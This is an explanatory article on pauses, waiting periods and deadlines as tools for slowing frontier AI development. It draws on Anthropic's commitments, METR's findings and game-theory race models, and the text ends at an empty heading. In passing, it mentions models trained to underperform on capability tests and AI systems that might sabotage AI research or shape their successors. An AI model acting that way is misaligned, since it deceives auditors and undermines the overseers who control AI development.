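# Short-term regulatory deadlines and moratoria as tools for steering AI development

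## What are regulatory deadlines and moratoria, and what are they meant to change?

A moratorium temporarily stops a defined activity, either by law or by agreement among the parties. A regulatory deadline is a date set by a public authority for meeting a stated requirement. Governments and scientists have long used these instruments to control whaling, nuclear tests, gene splicing and car exhaust. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI), and in a few cases have tried them.

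In debates about AI, a moratorium is usually called a "pause". The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A waiting period is a narrower restriction, under which a company may not use a newly trained model for a stated purpose until a fixed time has passed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted one in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) to improve future models. An example of a deadline is 2 August 2025, the date from which the European Union's AI Act required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary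 of their training data.

That last requirement is a modest target, one that most firms can meet at tolerable cost with methods that exist or are nearly ready. The opposite is a technology-forcing rule, which sets a target that nobody can meet with the technology in use at the time.

Pacing differs from a pause because development continues, only later or more slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are created. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same distinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down without halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. Häggström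 (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that the driver has to stop, while Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

### A moratorium on AI laws is something else

In American politics, "AI moratorium" often means a ban on regulating AI, which is nearly the opposite of a ban on building it. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow fifty different sets of rules. The Senate removed the clause that July by a vote of 99 to 1.

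The clause had the form of a moratorium, with a defined activity and a fixed end, but it restricted legislatures rather than companies. It also put nothing in place of the state laws. Amodei, who campaigned against the clause, objected to this. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls federal preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) without any federal rules "absurd". Mowshowitz does see room for preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes, but not on frontier models. The dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws continued after the vote and was still unresolved in late 2026.

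### How a company makes a frontier model, and where a measure can act

Developers build a frontier model in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Many thousands of chips run for weeks or months, processing a very large body of text, code and other data, and the model learns to predict what comes next. The resulting model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. In later training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, or for completing long tasks such as repairing a piece of software. The company then starts using the model internally for work such as writing code and running experiments. The last stage is release to customers, which may come months after internal use begins.

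A moratorium or a deadline can act at any of these points, and Anthropic's own measures in 2026 covered three of them. The Straits Times reported that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, in addition to the 14-day wait, and temporarily paused the general release of new frontier models.

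Later training is harder to single out because it uses the same chips and many of the same methods as everything else. The simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project avoids this problem by stopping all training. The government would require companies to use 100% of their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group concedes that companies could still generate training data for use after the pause, and that engineers could still make models cheaper to run. People in the field call such a stockpile of data, chips or methods an overhang, and it allows a burst of progress once the pause ends.

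The stage at which a rule applies matters more than it used to, because so much now happens before release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the models doing most to speed up Anthropic's research were unreleased, and that three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. A ban on release would not have stopped Anthropic from using all three to develop their successors. The weakness of a rule at pretraining is that it applies before anyone knows how capable the model will be, so the regulator has to rely on a proxy such as the amount of computing power.

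### Six choices that define any such measure

Measures with the same name can differ in almost every detail. Six choices define each measure: what activity it covers, whom it binds, what starts it, how long it lasts, what must be achieved in that time, and what ends it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait, in the wording that Häggström quotes, covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Under that wording, staff may still use the new model for safety research from the first day. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell the two kinds of research apart, because most research is a mixture and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. Its proposal to reserve computing power for safety research would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off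 capabilities research as safety research would then be funding discoveries that all its competitors could read.

The 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. A US statute would bind American companies, and a treaty could also bind companies in other countries.

A date, an event or a measurement can trigger a deadline or moratorium. Anthropic starts counting when it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so someone has to decide which models qualify. The AI Futures Project would rather have auditors measure capability on a common index of many tests, some of them private. It says companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but thinks auditors could probably catch this.

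Waiting periods vary widely in length. Anthropic's figure for itself is 14 days, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The AI Futures Project's version would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, roughly twenty times Anthropic's wait. Under a rule that long, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

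Then there is the work to be done in the time gained. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four priorities Amodei named:

- better day-to-day operations, such as monitoring and the sealed environments in which models train
- alignment, meaning research that keeps a model's behaviour in line with what its developers intend
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
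- testing

Anthropic says its pretraining delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is the company's own, and outsiders cannot tell from it how many of the issues were serious.

A moratorium's exit condition is the event, date or test that ends it. A date is easy to check, but the moratorium then ends whether or not the work is finished. Using a test makes the end depend on the work, but leads to arguments over who grades it. Anthropic's pretraining delay combines a date with a test. It runs to January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its own progress. Amodei has also suggested checkpoints, where a model that reaches a set level of capability could go no further until its developer had shown evidence of specific safety properties.

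### Why firms in a race may not slow down alone

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose its nearest competitor needs three months to match its present capability. If the company pauses for three months and the competitor does not, the company loses its lead, along with some of the customers, revenue and recruits that came with it. Everyone, including the competitor, shares any safety benefit from the pause. A company may therefore reasonably decline to go first even if it believes everyone should slow down. The gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommended is consistent with this.

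Governments have a similar worry about one another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition as a source of progress and a guard against concentrated power, and notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

Companies cannot easily settle the matter among themselves either, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

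Amodei believes that a company can lead others by example, which he calls a "race to the top", and there is some evidence for it. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

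### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. It is called "full" when humans no longer take part. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that AI systems were doing a growing share of the company's development work. It added that a system able to design and build its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable.

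METR's investigation, published on 5 November, gives the best outside estimate of how much AI has sped up AI development at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true figure and describes METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as very uncertain. Human researchers were still in charge and used the models mostly as assistants.

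METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on METR's word, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

Even the low end of that range matters for policy, because lawmaking does not speed up along with the models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observed that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A measure that takes effect in weeks and expires in months seems to avoid both problems. The waiting period targets self-improvement more directly, because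 it delays the point at which each new model starts work on the next.

### Three aims that people often confuse

"Buying time" can mean pursuing any of three separate aims. Anthropic named two of them in June, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, when it wrote that the world should have the option of a slowdown so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up.

The most commonly stated aim is to gain time for safety work. The value of that time depends on whether there is useful work to do. In his September essay, Amodei argued that there was little such work in 2023 because the models of the day could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by looking at bacteria. He thinks current models offer much to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

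Another aim is to change what companies build, possibly without delaying AI development much. The AI Futures Project hopes that limits on risk would lead companies to choose methods that are ten times less efficient but safer, or to avoid training that makes a model's written reasoning a poor guide to what it is doing. A deadline with a modest target mostly serves this aim, since it requires companies to change their product by a certain date without stopping their work.

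The remaining aim is to create the institutions that later rules will need, such as auditors with access, agreed measurements and an agency with some experience of the job. The AI Futures Project, for example, treats its temporary pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

A measure can fail at one aim and succeed at another. For example, a two-week waiting period allows very little time for alignment research, but it might be long enough to test whether an outside evaluator can verify that a company has complied.

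### The test of a changed outcome

Whatever a measure's aim, the way to judge it is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Its announced length is a poor guide. A pause should be judged by its net delay, which is how much later a capability arrives because of the pause, after allowing for work that continued during it and catching up afterwards.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied this test to Anthropic's commitment. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, they estimated that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. It is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, because research continues with the previous model, which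 is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions about how fast AI speeds up research, but the comparison is still the right one.

A deadline passes the same test if firms did something they would not have done without it. Mowshowitz points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release. They would therefore readily comply with a law requiring them to test by next summer, but the law would change very little unless it also let someone act on a bad result. The test is harder to apply to voluntary pauses, since a company may announce a delay that it needed for other reasons. Anthropic says that no safety or security incident prompted its decision to postpone pretraining. That is relevant, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether everything else would have been ready in November.

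A pause can also make the outcome worse, for example if the leading company stops and a less careful rival overtakes it.

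## When does a technology race need outside intervention?

The usual argument for an outside rule is that competition can leave all companies worse off when none wants to slow down alone. In some races, though, skipping safety work may be so dangerous that companies avoid it for their own sake, or so harmless that a rule would mostly waste time. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to tell these cases apart.

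In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model to study when a technology race needs regulation, since nobody has good data on such races. Teams in the model compete to be the first to dominate some field with AI, and each can go faster by skipping safety precautions. They mainly concluded that regulation helps only at certain levels of risk, and that what a regulator should encourage depends on how close the race is to its end.

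### How the model works

Two teams compete to complete a fixed number of development steps. In every round, each team either takes safety precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). Precautions cost money and take time, so an unsafe team gets through its steps faster. Both teams sell products along the way and share that market in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and if both finish together, they split it. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the risk grows the more often it skips them.

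| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to finish | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income per round, which the teams share | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe team, when a safe team's speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| p | Probability of disaster for a team that never takes precautions | any value from 0 to 1 |
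| q | Probability in each round that unsafe work comes to light, so that the team earns nothing from the market that round | any value from 0 to 1 |

Each of 100 teams is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it starts out safe and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round. The teams play in pairs, and instead of working out its best strategy, a team occasionally compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy. It nearly always copies a team that earns much more, but copies one that earns slightly more only a little over half the time. Now and then a team picks a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population.

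### The three zones of a short race

A race is short when the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is far larger than the income from one round. With the values above, the prize is worth 100 per round and market income is 4. The outcome then depends almost entirely on s and p, and market income, the cost of precautions and the chance of detection hardly matter.

Suppose first that every team makes the same choice. Safe teams tie and take half the prize each. Unsafe teams also tie, but they finish s times as fast, and each loses everything with probability p. The model measures earnings per round, so teams that are all unsafe earn on average s(1 − p) times as much as teams that are all safe. Teams therefore earn more by all being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s.

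Which strategy spreads, however, depends on how much each one wins and how fast. Against a safe opponent, a safe team wins half the prize and an unsafe team wins all of it. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe team wins nothing and an unsafe team wins half. If both kinds of opponent are equally likely, an unsafe team wins three times as much on average, and s times as fast, provided that no disaster happens. If the probability of disaster is p, safety spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, so p has to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

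These two boundaries divide short races into three zones:

- In the compliance zone, where p is above 1 − 1/(3s), skipping safety is so risky that teams learn to avoid it without a rule.
- In the dilemma zone, where p lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), teams would earn more if all were safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads.
- In the innovation zone, where p is below 1 − 1/s, speed is worth more than the risk costs, and the unsafe strategy both spreads and pays best.

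When unsafe teams develop 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the dilemma zone covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. At a probability of 0.6, unsafe teams take over and earn about 60% of what they would have earned if everyone had been safe. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this zone. The conditionally safe strategy does not help, because a team that falls behind in the first round has already lost the prize and gains little by retaliating.

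In this model, the most dangerous races need no rule. A disaster strikes the team that caused it, so a high enough risk deters teams by itself.

### What a waiting period could change

The model contains no deadlines, pauses or waiting periods, so applying it to them is an interpretation, not a finding by Han and colleagues. The obvious link is s, the speed a team gains by skipping safety.

Suppose that building a new model takes 60 days and proper safety work takes another 30. A safe team then needs 90 days per step and an unsafe team needs 60, so s is 1.5. Let the disaster probability be 0.75, just inside the dilemma zone. Now suppose a regulator makes every team wait 15 days after finishing a model before using it to build the next one. The unsafe team's step grows to 75 days, but the safe team still needs only 90 because it does half of its safety work during the wait. The ratio s falls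 to 1.2, which lowers the upper boundary of the dilemma zone to 0.72. The disaster probability is now above that boundary, so the race is in the compliance zone, where safety spreads.

The average prize money per round shows why, leaving out the small market income:

| | s = 1.5 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team against a safe team | 50 | 50 |
| Safe team against an unsafe team | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe team against a safe team | 37.5 | 30 |
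| Unsafe team against an unsafe team | 18.75 | 15 |
| Safe team, average of both opponents | 25 | 25 |
| Unsafe team, average of both opponents | 28.1 | 22.5 |

A wait of the same length can succeed or fail depending on whether the team can do safety work during it. If the 15 days are added to the time that work takes, the steps take 105 and 75 days and s falls only to 1.4. The boundary is then 0.76, and the unsafe strategy still spreads. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the helpful kind because it exempts safety research.

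A 30-day wait would be far more effective than a 15-day one. It would be long enough to complete all the safety work, so the unsafe team would gain no time by skipping it. The two teams would tie, and the unsafe team would have taken extra risk without gaining an advantage. In a short race, safety would then spread at any level of risk.

The table also shows that the kind of problem the two teams face depends on the probability of disaster. At a probability of 0.75, a team that knows its opponent is safe does better by being safe too, since 50 is more than 37.5. Its problem is that it can't be sure the opponent is safe. Below a probability of about 0.67 (still with s at 1.5), it would do better to cheat even if it were sure. Verification alone might solve the problem near the top of the dilemma zone, but lower down there also has to be a penalty for cheating.

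Suppose a deadline sets a modest target, requiring every team from a certain date to run tests that make up 10 of the 30 days of safety work. An otherwise unsafe team now needs 70 days per step, s is about 1.29, and the boundary falls to 0.74. If the probability of disaster stayed at 0.75, the race would be just outside the dilemma zone. But the required tests probably also make disaster less likely. If they cut its probability to 0.5, the race returns to the dilemma zone, because skipping the remaining safety work has become less frightening. The rule has still made the race less dangerous, but it has not made competitors want to do more than it requires.

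One reason not to read too much into the example is that lowering s moves both boundaries of the dilemma zone. At s = 1.2, the zone starts at a disaster probability of 0.17 instead of 0.33, and it is wider. In a race with a disaster probability of 0.25, teams would now earn more if they were all safe, but the unsafe strategy would still spread.

The other is the number of competitors. Han and colleagues extend the model to N teams, and the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Cutting s from 1.5 to 1.2 lowers the boundary only from 0.88 to 0.85 with three teams, and from 0.94 to 0.93 with five. A race with a disaster probability of 0.75 stays in the dilemma zone with either number of teams, because having more teams makes it more likely that at least one skips safety and wins. With three or more teams, the wait has to remove the speed advantage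 completely to take such a race out of the zone. Frontier AI has more than two developers, so a partial wait may achieve very little.

### Why a long race calls for different advice

In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so teams care mainly about their income from the market. With a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Two safe teams each earn 1 per round, which is half the market minus the cost of precautions. Two unsafe teams each earn 2, unless disaster strikes. If nobody monitors them, two unsafe teams therefore earn more on average than two safe ones as long as the probability of disaster, p, is below 0.5.

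Conditional safety becomes a strong strategy here, because an unsafe opponent can exploit it for only one round out of many. It spreads wherever p is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, teams are more careful than is good for their own average earnings. For that range, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking, for example by monitoring less, which is the opposite of their advice for short races.

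Members of the group, writing in The Conversation, called the two kinds of race "AI sprints" and "AI marathons". They concluded that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. This supports quick, temporary measures if a decisive advance in AI is close. But people who disagree about how close it is will disagree about regulation, even if they agree about the danger. Someone who expects AI systems to start building their successors within a year or two sees a sprint, while someone who expects decades of ordinary competition for customers sees a marathon, in which a pause would mostly delay useful products.

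But the advice for long races rests on the basic model's weak assumption that a disaster ruins only the team that was unsafe from the start. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster can wipe out the competitor's gains too. This changed little in short races, but in long ones the range in which teams are too careful shrank and then disappeared. The disasters that people fear most from frontier AI would harm more than the company responsible, so the case for encouraging risk in a long AI race is much weaker than in the basic model.

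### Punishment, rewards and over-regulation

If a race is in the dilemma zone, it matters which kind of intervention works. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, but lose some speed themselves. In practice, this might mean reporting a competitor to the authorities or refusing to work with it.

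Punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, especially when it slowed the punisher only a little and the target a lot. It could work even when both teams lost the same amount of speed, in which case harsher punishment worked better. If the penalty was large enough to stop both teams, safe behaviour prevailed throughout the zone. This halt is the closest any of these models comes to a moratorium, although it has no end date and is triggered by one team's breach.

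In the innovation zone, however, punishment that is effective and easy to impose drives out unsafe teams even though the population as a whole earns more with them. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In their model, a sanction can work as intended and still do harm because the regulator has misjudged the risk.

In the same study, rewards did not suppress useful innovation when risk was low. Safe teams could reward other safe teams by sharing knowledge or staff to speed them up. Teams that helped stayed rare, since others could accept help and give nothing back, but they still made it easier for safe behavior to return after unsafe teams had taken over. In the dilemma zone, rewards were usually no better than punishment. They did better when helping slowed the giver a lot but sped up its partner much more, for example when a team gave up 1.5 units of speed to give its partner 3.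 Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and punishment once it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

A moratorium that covers everyone resembles the blanket sanction, so the same objection applies. An end date softens the objection, because a mistaken moratorium then stops doing harm without anyone repealing it. None of these studies tested this effect, and an end date only helps if governments let the moratorium lapse.

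Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a sanction that a regulator could apply without knowing the risk. Before a race, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. Only a team that breaks the commitment faces punishment, either from the other team or from an outside institution. A team that openly refuses to commit can take risks freely.

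A team that refuses to commit to precautions cannot exploit careful competitors, because teams willing to commit also skip precautions when their opponent refuses. In the simulations, teams that openly took risks dominated when the probability of disaster was low. Teams that made commitments and punished violators dominated when it was intermediate, and when it was high, teams behaved safely without any agreement. Each was the best outcome at that level of risk. This arrangement worked less well when punishment was inefficient, because some teams then made commitments and broke them.

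*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares three cases. Without incentives, there is too much unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Blanket sanctions reduce unsafe work but also stifle useful work when risk is low. Commitments with sanctions avoid both problems.

The commitment model gives qualified support to voluntary pauses. Pledges work in the model because somebody can punish a breach and because others stop being careful when a competitor refuses to sign. A unilateral promise such as Anthropic's has neither feature. The model also assumes that each agreement is private to two teams, so a team can be careful towards one competitor and careless towards another. A company that sells one frontier model to everybody cannot do this. If a disaster would harm outsiders, they have good reason to object to a system that lets the least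 careful company opt out.

### When competitors are unequal

All the models so far give every team the same position in the market. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed teams in networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. When every team had the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the earlier models. When a few teams had very many links and many others had few, as in real industries, unsafe behaviour was much less common, and the dilemma zone in short races shrank but did not disappear.

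Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, converting a few of these hubs led many other teams to act more safely and did comparatively little damage where risk-taking was useful. In long races, converting only the largest hub, a single team making up 0.1% of the population, was enough to make every team safe in most runs, including when that was undesirable.

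Binding only the few leading companies may not be enough, though it would make a short moratorium much easier to arrange. Hubs have influence in this model because they compete in many races at once, earn more in total, and so attract imitators. When the simulation divided each team's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of unequal networks largely disappeared. A leading AI company that paused would likewise have to keep earning more than its competitors for others to want to copy it.

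### Two countries racing for AGI

Governments can be competitors too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, analyses two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. A country that accelerates is more likely to be first if the other does not. If either accelerates, both bear a shared harm, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

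Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16 more. If the shared cost is 10, it still gains by accelerating, and so does the other country. Both therefore accelerate, and each expects 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

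If the shared cost is 30, a country no longer benefits from accelerating alone. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will face the cost anyway and would rather not come second as well. In this situation, which game theorists call a coordination game, the countries need a way to settle on caution together and to check on each other afterwards. The obstacle to caution has shifted from temptation to lack of assurance, as it does near the top of the dilemma zone in the race between companies. In the RAND game, this shift depends on how large the shared cost is compared with the gain from accelerating alone, and on both countries assessing both amounts similarly.

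Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, which bears more directly on pauses. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation fails from the start. Both sides defect in the last round because neither can be punished afterward. Since that defection is certain, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. When nobody knows which round is the last, patient players can cooperate because each fears retaliation.

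A pause with a fixed end date resembles a game with a known last round. If two countries agree to stop until 30 June and have arranged nothing for July, each has a reason to restart in secret in June and to suspect the other of doing so. An exit condition that neither side can predict would weaken this incentive, and so would a further agreement that begins when the pause ends. The problem is much smaller for a national law with penalties for companies, because a court can still fine a company in July for what it did in June. It does not arise in a coordination game, where neither country wants to restart first.

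In a more realistic version, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, both countries collect ordinary returns from AI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if caution earns good returns in the meantime. In the example with a shared cost of 10, suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, caution needs to earn only 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone to be stable. With a 50% chance, it needs to earn 6 more. Agreements are therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close, which matches what Han and colleagues found for short races.

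Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in the model. Both countries have the same payoffs and information, AGI is certain to come, and the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second country's acceleration added to the danger, it would make sense to hold back even when the rival accelerated. The model also leaves out any advantage from following, such as learning from the leader's mistakes, and the actual gap between the leading countries, which would matter for all of this.

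### How far the assumptions hold

The race model is most useful to a regulator who knows p and s, but nobody knows either for frontier AI. If s is 1.5, someone who puts the probability of disaster at 10% would place the race in the innovation zone and oppose any rule, while someone who puts it at 50% would place it in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues prefer commitments to sanctions because regulators often cannot tell the zones apart early in a technology's life.

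The boundary of the innovation zone is also too high for a technology that can harm bystanders. The model measures social welfare as the average earnings of the competing teams, which leaves out the public. If each disaster also caused outsiders losses nine times as large as the team's own, the boundary would fall to a tenth of its value, from 0.33 to about 0.03, and a race with a 10% disaster probability would no longer be in the innovation zone. Over-regulation would still be possible, but over a far smaller range of risks than in the published diagrams. The dilemma zone would grow, because its upper boundary depends only on what the teams stand to lose and so would not move.

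Frontier AI development also differs from the model's single race for a single prize. Han and colleagues say that AGI would require solving several subproblems, with races of different lengths, and that their model does not cover this. The winner-takes-all assumption also exaggerates the importance of small leads. In the model, a team that is 1% faster takes the whole prize, whereas a real company that releases a similar product a few weeks late still finds customers. If coming second is reasonably profitable, a partial wait could do more good than the formulas imply. Recursive self-improvement has the opposite effect, because a company that uses each new AI system to build the next may find that a small lead grows, while the model keeps s constant.

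The race model assumes that firms imitate each other, which is reasonable for hundreds of firms that learn over many races which habits succeed. It fits a handful of AI companies less well, because their managers plan ahead and may get only one attempt at the final step. The model's results are also long-run averages, whereas nobody can learn from a disaster in a one-off race. The RAND game assumes careful calculation instead of imitation and still produces the same conflict between private and common interest. The conflict therefore probably doesn't depend on the imitation rule, though the exact boundaries may.

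Finally, the race model includes no government, and the probability of detection is fixed. When Han and colleagues add an institution that punishes broken commitments, it uses no resources to do so and never punishes the wrong team. Real governments act late, depend on companies for information and compromise with them. In the waiting-period example, suppose there are five teams and lobbying cuts the wait from 30 days to 15. The 30-day wait would have removed the reward for skipping safety, but the 15-day wait would leave the race in the dilemma zone and still delay every company by 15 days.

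## How much delay does a short pause produce?

A six-week pause rarely delays anything by six weeks. The net delay depends on the length of the pause (L), the share of normal progress that continues during it (c), and the share of the lost progress that companies recover afterwards (r):

Net delay = L × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

Suppose a government stops the training of frontier models for six weeks. Engineers still clean data, fix tools and run small experiments, so they make 30% of their normal progress. The pause therefore puts development behind by 70% of six weeks, or 4.2 weeks. When training resumes, the companies use the new chips and promising ideas that have accumulated to make up half of that delay. The net delay is 2.1 weeks, or about 15 days.

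The 30% and the half are illustrative, and the net delay depends heavily on them. If 60% of progress continued and companies recovered 80% of the rest, the net delay would be just over three days. If no progress continued and companies recovered none of the loss, it would be the full six weeks. Because the terms multiply, being strict about one does not make up for being lax about the other. A pause that stopped all research but let companies recover half of the loss would still delay progress by only three weeks.

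The wording of a pause largely determines how much progress continues during it and how much is made up afterward. Under the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would have to spend all or most of their computing power on serving outside customers. A company could get round this by having a customer generate training data with its models and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data or on logs of how customers use the models. Without those two conditions, companies would make more progress both during the pause and in catching up after it.

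### What six weeks are worth in capability

A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, Anthropic put its doubling time at roughly four months. Six weeks is about 0.35 of a doubling, so the horizon would grow by about 27% in that time (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27). A company that lost six full weeks would therefore have a model with a horizon about 21% shorter than it otherwise would, for example 7.9 hours instead of ten.

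With the net delay of 2.1 weeks from the example, the gap shrinks to about 8%. Slower progress would also make it smaller. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR estimated before 2026, a full six-week delay would produce a gap of only 13%.

### Waiting periods and the length of a generation

Unlike a single pause, a waiting period recurs with every new model. The simplest assumption is that no progress occurs during the wait, so each generation takes longer by the full length of the wait. The effect then depends on how long a generation would have taken without it.

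| Time per generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% longer | 50% longer | 75% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 3 times as long | 4 times as long |
| 10 days | 2.4 times as long | 7 times as long | 10 times as long |

A fixed wait therefore matters more the faster AI builds AI. A 14-day wait would barely slow a company that needs four months for each model, but a company whose AI systems could build a successor in ten days would spend more than half its time waiting. Amodei seems to have the second case in mind, since he treats speed limits against full recursive self-improvement as a separate principle for legislation from pacing the frontier.

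The total delay depends on how many model generations are still to come. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will need six more generations after recursive self-improvement takes off to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

These totals are upper limits, because staff keep working with the previous model during a wait. Suppose research with the older model goes 90% as fast as with the new one. A 14-day wait then adds 1.4 days, or about 1%, to a 120-day generation. The delay is proportionally larger if AI does nearly all the research and each model works twice as fast as the one before. In that case, the older model does seven days' worth of work during the wait and the new one finishes the remaining three, so a ten-day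 generation takes 17 days. That is still a smaller delay than the one in the table. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, which lets research continue, 60-day waits produced a total delay of 126 days, far less than the 360 days that six full waits would add.

A longer wait widens the gap between the model that researchers may use and the newest one. If horizons double every four months, a model that finished training 14 days ago is about 8% behind, while one that finished nine months ago has roughly a fifth of the newest model's horizon. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is therefore much stronger than its length alone suggests. The group also favors the rule because it postpones the point at which AI systems can sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve their own ends. It expects the rule to appeal to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming, since they would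 expect it to change little.

It is unclear how long a generation takes today. Going by the dates in The Indian Express, the three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic finished training roughly six weeks apart, and 14 days is a third of that. But companies can train several models at once, so the time between two finished models may be much shorter than the time it took to make either.

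### How much AI already speeds up AI research

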